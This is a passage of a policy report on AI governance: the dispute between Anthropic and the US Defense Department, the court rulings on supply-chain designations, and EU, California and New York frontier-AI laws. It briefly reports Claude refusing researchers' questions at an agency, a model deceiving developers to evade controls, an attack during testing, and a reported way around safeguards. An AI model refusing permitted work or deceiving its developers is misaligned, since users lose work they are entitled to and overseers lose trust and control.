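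According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with official approval.

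The order clearly shows that someone outside the company can forbid a release, but it is poor evidence of good supervision because officials gave no written explanation that customers or independent experts could examine. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude when it fell out with Anthropic. In July 2025 the two had signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

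*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it had to trust the department to comply.

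On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, after which he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

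Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The department issued formal designations in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
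|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### Why the two courts disagreed

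Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, but had largely abandoned that claim, leaving the argument that it could not trust the company. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for its opinions.

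The appeals court asked whether the department's worry was reasonable, and deferred to the department on national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The majority did not require hostile intent, because a refusal during combat could lead to deaths whatever the supplier's motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required hostile intent.

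The majority has a point about reliability, because an army can't plan around software that may refuse an order. But the evidence of refusals was thin. Lin's account shows that the agency was using Claude's commercial version rather than the government one, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also excused the department for not giving Anthropic the required notice, because it thought the error had made no difference.

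In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the department can still order contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it.

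The US government is punishing Anthropic while also seeking to use its most dangerous model. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is expanding Glasswing alongside US government partners.

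### Whether government pressure makes Anthropic accountable

Voters can replace the president and Congress can change the law, so the government has a better claim than Amodei to decide how an army fights. Anthropic says it agrees that military decisions belong to the department. The company also had no real veto, since Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers.

But the department wanted Anthropic to stop setting conditions on the department's own use of Claude. It did not ask for a say in who gets Mythos, or for independent checks on Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic had agreed, officials would have decided when to use AI for mass surveillance, limited only by laws that Amodei considered out of date. Control over that use would have moved from a company to the executive branch, which already has more power to do harm. The public would have learned no more about those decisions and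 gained no new way to challenge them.

The appeals court's ruling may let the government use the law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is a litigant's description, and courts can still review each designation. But a supplier that sees its model being misused now has a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

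Anthropic could challenge the government's designations in court. It took six months to win a final ruling against one and lost its challenge to the other, but in both cases officials had to defend their reasons before independent judges. The lawsuits also made emails and contract terms public. If Anthropic refuses a water company access to Mythos, the company has no comparable way to make Anthropic explain its decision, and neither the designations nor the June order created one.

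## Laws that bind a developer whatever its legal form

The US government acted against one company, Anthropic, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to any developer whose models meet certain criteria. Legal form is not one of the criteria, so a charity or a trust-controlled company gets no automatic exemption. A developer can still have light duties, or none, if it only does research, earns little revenue or has not released a model. A laboratory funded by donations or investors is more likely than an ordinary company to meet one of these conditions.

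### What triggers each law

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) on the European market. Its definition of a provider includes any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", whether it sells the model or gives it away. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

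California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they have released it. That threshold is ten times the EU figure (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

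| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for basic duties | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Training a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |
| Trigger for heavier duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Also having revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The same as in California |
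| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The clusters that philanthropists pay for are now large enough for these thresholds to matter. Suppose an H100 chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. A training run on Gefion's original 1,528 chips would pass the EU threshold after about six months and the American one after about five years. On 10,000 such chips, the number of GPUs Biohub plans to have by 2028, it would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and the American one after nine and a half months.

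All three laws apply only to general models. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside them, however much computing power it used, even though help with biological weapons was among the dangers legislators had in mind.

### What developers must disclose

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also notify the AI Office, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. An open licence can remove some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.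 DeepSeek therefore could not avoid the stricter rules by releasing such a model under an open licence.

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) divides developers into two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

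SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to struggle to keep a strict rule has a reason to write a vague one. The California and New York laws don't require an outside audit, but Illinois will require one from 2028.

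SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No known harm from the attack on Hugging Face comes close to those thresholds. The attack might qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report the attack.

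New York's version, published by the State Senate, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keeps the same definition. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will get annual summaries that do not name the developers, so officials will learn much more from these laws than the models' users will.

### OpenAI, a research charity and a foundation with computers

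OpenAI Group sells models in Europe, earns far more than $500 million a year and almost certainly trains above both computing thresholds. The heavier duties of all three laws therefore apply to it (in New York, from January), even though a charity chooses its directors. The American laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, counting any person or organisation that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. OpenAI therefore could not get below the revenue threshold by moving income between the company and the Foundation.

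A charity that trained an equally large model purely for research would be exempt from the EU's AI Act, because Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If the charity later let anyone download the model, it would probably become a provider, because the Act also covers free models. It could argue that it was not supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act's definition of supplying a market requires, but this argument would be weaker if it released models regularly.

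California's SB 53 has no research exemption, so the charity would become a frontier developer as soon as it began a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Donations might also make it a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, because SB 53 does not define gross revenue and American charities normally record donations as revenue. A charity that received $600 million in gifts in one year could therefore count as large, while a company that raised $7 billion by selling shares would not, since investors' money is not revenue.

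New York's RAISE Act defines a person to include "any other nongovernmental organization", so it almost certainly covers charities. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to researchers in New York. A research charity without accreditation gets no exemption.

A foundation that only owns computers has no duties as a developer under any of these laws. If a Danish start-up trained a large model on Gefion and sold it, the start-up would be the provider, and the AI Act's rules for such models would not require the Novo Nordisk Foundation to disclose who else used the machine. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity and plans of some customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed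 it.

SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and to recommend how the state should choose the cluster's users and projects. Gefion's owners, by contrast, never had to consult the public about how to choose theirs. The Californian plan depends on the legislature funding it.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The laboratory has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, when the laboratory still had no product, and that Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. In late August Globes wrote that the laboratory could be about to unveil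 its first model. Safe Superintelligence has not said publicly whether it has passed either computing threshold.

If a developer has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model but has released nothing and earned nothing, the AI Act would impose few if any duties on it, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but a preamble can only help courts interpret the rules. Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That is a good argument when a model is being prepared for customers, but it is weaker when a laboratory keeps the model to itself.

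Under California's SB 53, Safe Superintelligence would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and refrain from punishing safety staff who warn officials. It would not have to publish a framework or tell the state about risks from models it used internally. The law provides civil penalties only for large developers, so the attorney general could not fine the company under it for hiding an incident. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

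The gap would continue after a successful launch. If the laboratory started selling a model in January 2027 and earned $10 billion by December, the heavier Californian duties would begin in 2028, because the test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. The EU's duties would begin as soon as the laboratory placed the model on the European market.

Under the affiliate rule, some other private laboratories count as "large" much earlier. High-Flyer's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's because Liang Wenfeng controls both, and SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's. A laboratory whose funder also controls a profitable business can therefore be "large" before it sells anything. A venture capital investor's revenue does not count unless the investor gains control of the laboratory. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million, but its revenue would count only if it controlled Safe Superintelligence,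 and there is no public sign that it does.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act might have covered the laboratory, because it defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The state replaced that spending test with the $500 million revenue test to match California more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

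Revenue has practical advantages as a test. Accountants already measure it, a developer knows the previous year's figure before it trains its next model, and a high threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. But the danger from a model depends on what it can do and how well its developer controls it, and revenue is a poor measure of either. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing.

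California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 (AGORA's copy) that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, so that the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced" ones. A laboratory with $7 billion is well-resourced even if it has no customers.

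### How large a penalty could be

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the company's annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. The figure is unaudited and projects a short period over a whole year, so actual revenue for the year was probably lower. On an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be 3%, or $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, which OpenAI would take in about every 26 minutes. California would need to prove 600 violations to reach the EU figure, and New York would need to prove about 200.

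For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum EU fine is a flat €15 million. That could ruin a small research charity, but it would be less than 0.3% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

The Commission's other powers are more of a threat to a rich developer. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and require the provider to reduce its risks, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On 11 September 2026 a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would work well against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but would be much less effective against weights that people had already downloaded.

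SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give state officials a comparable power to take a dangerous model off the market. California is suing OpenAI for an order to change how the company works, but it is doing so under other state laws.

### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission began using its powers within weeks of getting them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so 24 August is more likely.

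Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports mention only one group of more than 30 companies, in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named any of the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether a charity or a laboratory without a product was among them.

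The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that a request comes before any formal investigation and does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48. The requests show that the Commission can question dozens of developers quickly, but not yet that it will order a powerful company to change a model.

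Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the answers. Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 scientific experts also advises the Commission and should help with difficult evaluations, but it does not replace full-time investigators.

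Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. A hospital that thought a provider was hiding a dangerous fault could therefore alert a regulator with the power to demand documents, though it could not make the regulator open a case.

### Owners and directors

None of these laws regulates who may own a developer, who sits on its board or how many votes a founder may hold. Under the AI Act, the EU can order changes to a model but cannot dismiss the directors who approved it. While complying with every rule, Anthropic's founders could keep their Class F share and Musk could keep choosing most of SpaceX's directors.

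SB 53 requires a large developer to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. These reports could help inform part-time directors such as those on OpenAI's safety committee, though a quarterly report would be too slow for a test that goes wrong within days.

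New York requires large developers to disclose their main owners. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or when important details change. A privately held developer must name everyone with an interest of at least 5%, which in OpenAI's case would include the Foundation and Microsoft. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

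If the developer or its parent company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold rises to 50%. The law does not specify whether an "interest" means votes or a share of the profits. Musk and Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes at their companies but own less than half of the shares. The form filed with New York might therefore omit the people in control, although listed companies must already disclose large shareholdings to investors.

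If Safe Superintelligence had trained a frontier model and Nvidia bought a controlling stake in it, Nvidia's revenue would make the laboratory a large developer in both states. The laboratory would have to name Nvidia as its owner to operate the model in New York. The RAISE Act would not let New York block the purchase or object to the directors Nvidia chose.
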